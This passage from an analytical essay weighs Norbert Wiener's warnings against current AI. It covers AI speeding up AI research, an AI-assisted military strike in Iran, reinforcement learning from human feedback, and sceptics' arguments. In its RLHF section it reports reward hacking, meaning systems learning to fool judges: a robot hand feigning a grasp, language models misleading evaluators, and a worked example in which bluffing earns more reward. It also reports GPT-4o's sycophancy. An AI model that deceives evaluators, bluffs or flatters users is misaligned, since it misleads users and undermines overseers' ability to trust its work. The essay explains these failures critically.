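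Even a true doubling of the pace of progress isn't an intelligence explosion. Three years at twice the old pace bring six years' worth of progress, whereas three years in which the pace doubles each year bring 2 + 4 + 8 = 14. METR measured only the first doubling, but it found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, which is some reason to expect another. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

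Cade's argument about competition fits Anthropic's case particularly well. According to Mowshowitz's reading in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the company's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and it tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. The company also warns in the filing that it "may lose visibility" into some of its processes, which might become hard for any group of people to understand and control. Anthropic therefore acknowledges the danger in a legal document but continues because it expects others to go ahead without it.

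### Who chose the targets?

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026 led to a serious dispute about handing decisions to machines. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) reported that Maven, a military system from the software company Palantir, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI.

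Palantir replied that there was no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a person makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

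Until it does, nobody outside can say whether AI contributed to the deaths at Minab. Armies have also bombed the wrong building because of old information when no computers were involved. But the pace matters whatever the cause. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. Twenty teams working around the clock would have less than half an hour for each target, and a team that started from a list with the evidence already assembled would have to notice what was missing from it. Ascher pointed out in 1962 that once a machine has chosen the relevant facts, a person's decision can be an obvious last step.

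Amodei's answer also recalls Weizenbaum's complaint that such systems have no authors. Amodei heads the company that made the model, yet he did not know whether it had been involved. This need not be an excuse of the kind Wiener's gadget worshipers make, since a supplier may have no access to a secret military system. But the software company, the model's developer and the officers can still each blame someone else for a death.

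### People as critics

Wiener suggested that a human critic judge a machine's work when nobody can write down its goal. For example, a translator could pick the best of the machine's versions. Developers adopted a very similar method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers and choose the one they prefer. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to score answers in a way that predicts these choices, and developers then train the language model to earn high scores. They usually model the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B as 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is A's score minus B's. Equal scores give a 50 per cent chance, and a 2-point lead for A gives 88 per cent.

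The method can teach things that are very hard to specify. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip with about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time. Long Ouyang and colleagues applied the method to language models in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). People preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion adjustable numbers that was trained this way to those of a model with 175 billion that was not. Much of today's models' skill at doing what people mean comes from this kind of training. It is the most successful of Wiener's practical suggestions, though its developers may not have got the idea from him.

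Training on human feedback fails where the judges can't tell good work from bad. In one early experiment, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball learned to place itself between the ball and the camera, so that it only seemed to be holding the ball, and the human judges approved. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found a subtler version in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They gave people a few minutes to judge a model's answers to hard reading questions and programming tasks. After training on human feedback, the model was better at convincing the judges but no better at the tasks, and the judges more often approved wrong answers.

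An example with invented numbers shows why training pushes this way. Suppose a model knows the answer to 70 per cent of questions. Judges give 10 points for an answer they think is right, take away 5 for one they catch as wrong, and give nothing when the model admits that it doesn't know. An honest model averages 7 points. If a model bluffs on the other 30 per cent and the judges catch 60 per cent of the bluffs, it averages 7 + 0.3 × (0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 5) = 7.3 points, so training favours bluffing. If the judges catch 80 per cent, the bluffing model averages 6.4 points, so training favours honesty. With these penalties, honesty scores higher only if the judges catch more than two thirds of the bluffs.

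Critics can also reward the wrong thing without making a factual mistake. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o days after releasing it because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had given weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Users who gave a thumbs-up may have sincerely liked the answer. Wiener had imagined the critic as a trusted expert, not as many customers whom the machine was meant to please.

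Human critics are also slow. According to Zinner, Anthropic plans to record critical activity in its AI development and have AI search the records for security threats and worrying behaviour by people and AI systems. This is one version of the "program-understanding programs" that Michie's group asked for in 1972. It solves the problem of speed, but somebody still has to check the AI that does the searching.

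### Alarms that came to nothing

Freethink presents Wiener as one of a long line of false prophets. In its account, the machines that Butler and Wiener warned about did not take over, and each new alarmist says that this time is different. Wiener made that argument in 1959, acknowledging that Butler's prediction had not come true but arguing that machines had since advanced enough to make it plausible.

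The usual explanation for the lack of a disaster is that the conditions for one did not yet exist. Wiener warned about machines that learn, act faster than people can follow, pursue a badly stated purpose and control something important. For decades after his death, most computers ran fixed programs, and the ones that learned mainly played games or sorted data.

The more years the warning's conditions have held without a catastrophe, the stronger the evidence against it. Suppose the warning implies a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe in each year that its conditions hold, and the sceptics' view implies no chance. If the conditions had held for all 66 years since *Science* printed the lecture, the warning would imply a chance of 0.99⁶⁶, or about 52 per cent, of no catastrophe so far, and the absence of one would favour the sceptics by nearly 2 to 1. If the conditions have held for only two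 years, that chance is 98 per cent, and the absence of a catastrophe is almost no evidence against the warning.

The sceptics can fairly object that someone could give this reply forever. Good guessed 1978 as the date of events that still have not happened, and anyone who trusted his dates would have prepared several decades too soon. We also cannot rerun the Cold War to find out whether learning machines never started a nuclear war because the danger was small or because people were careful about what they let machines decide.

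The reply is useful only if the people who give it name the conditions beforehand and admit when they have been met. Wiener named his, and AI now meets several of them, with models that learn from rewards, cheat on their tests and finish work faster than people can read it. AI's control over important things is spreading more unevenly. If that control becomes widespread and many more years pass without serious harm, those years will be much better evidence for the sceptics than the three-quarters of a century that Freethink counts.
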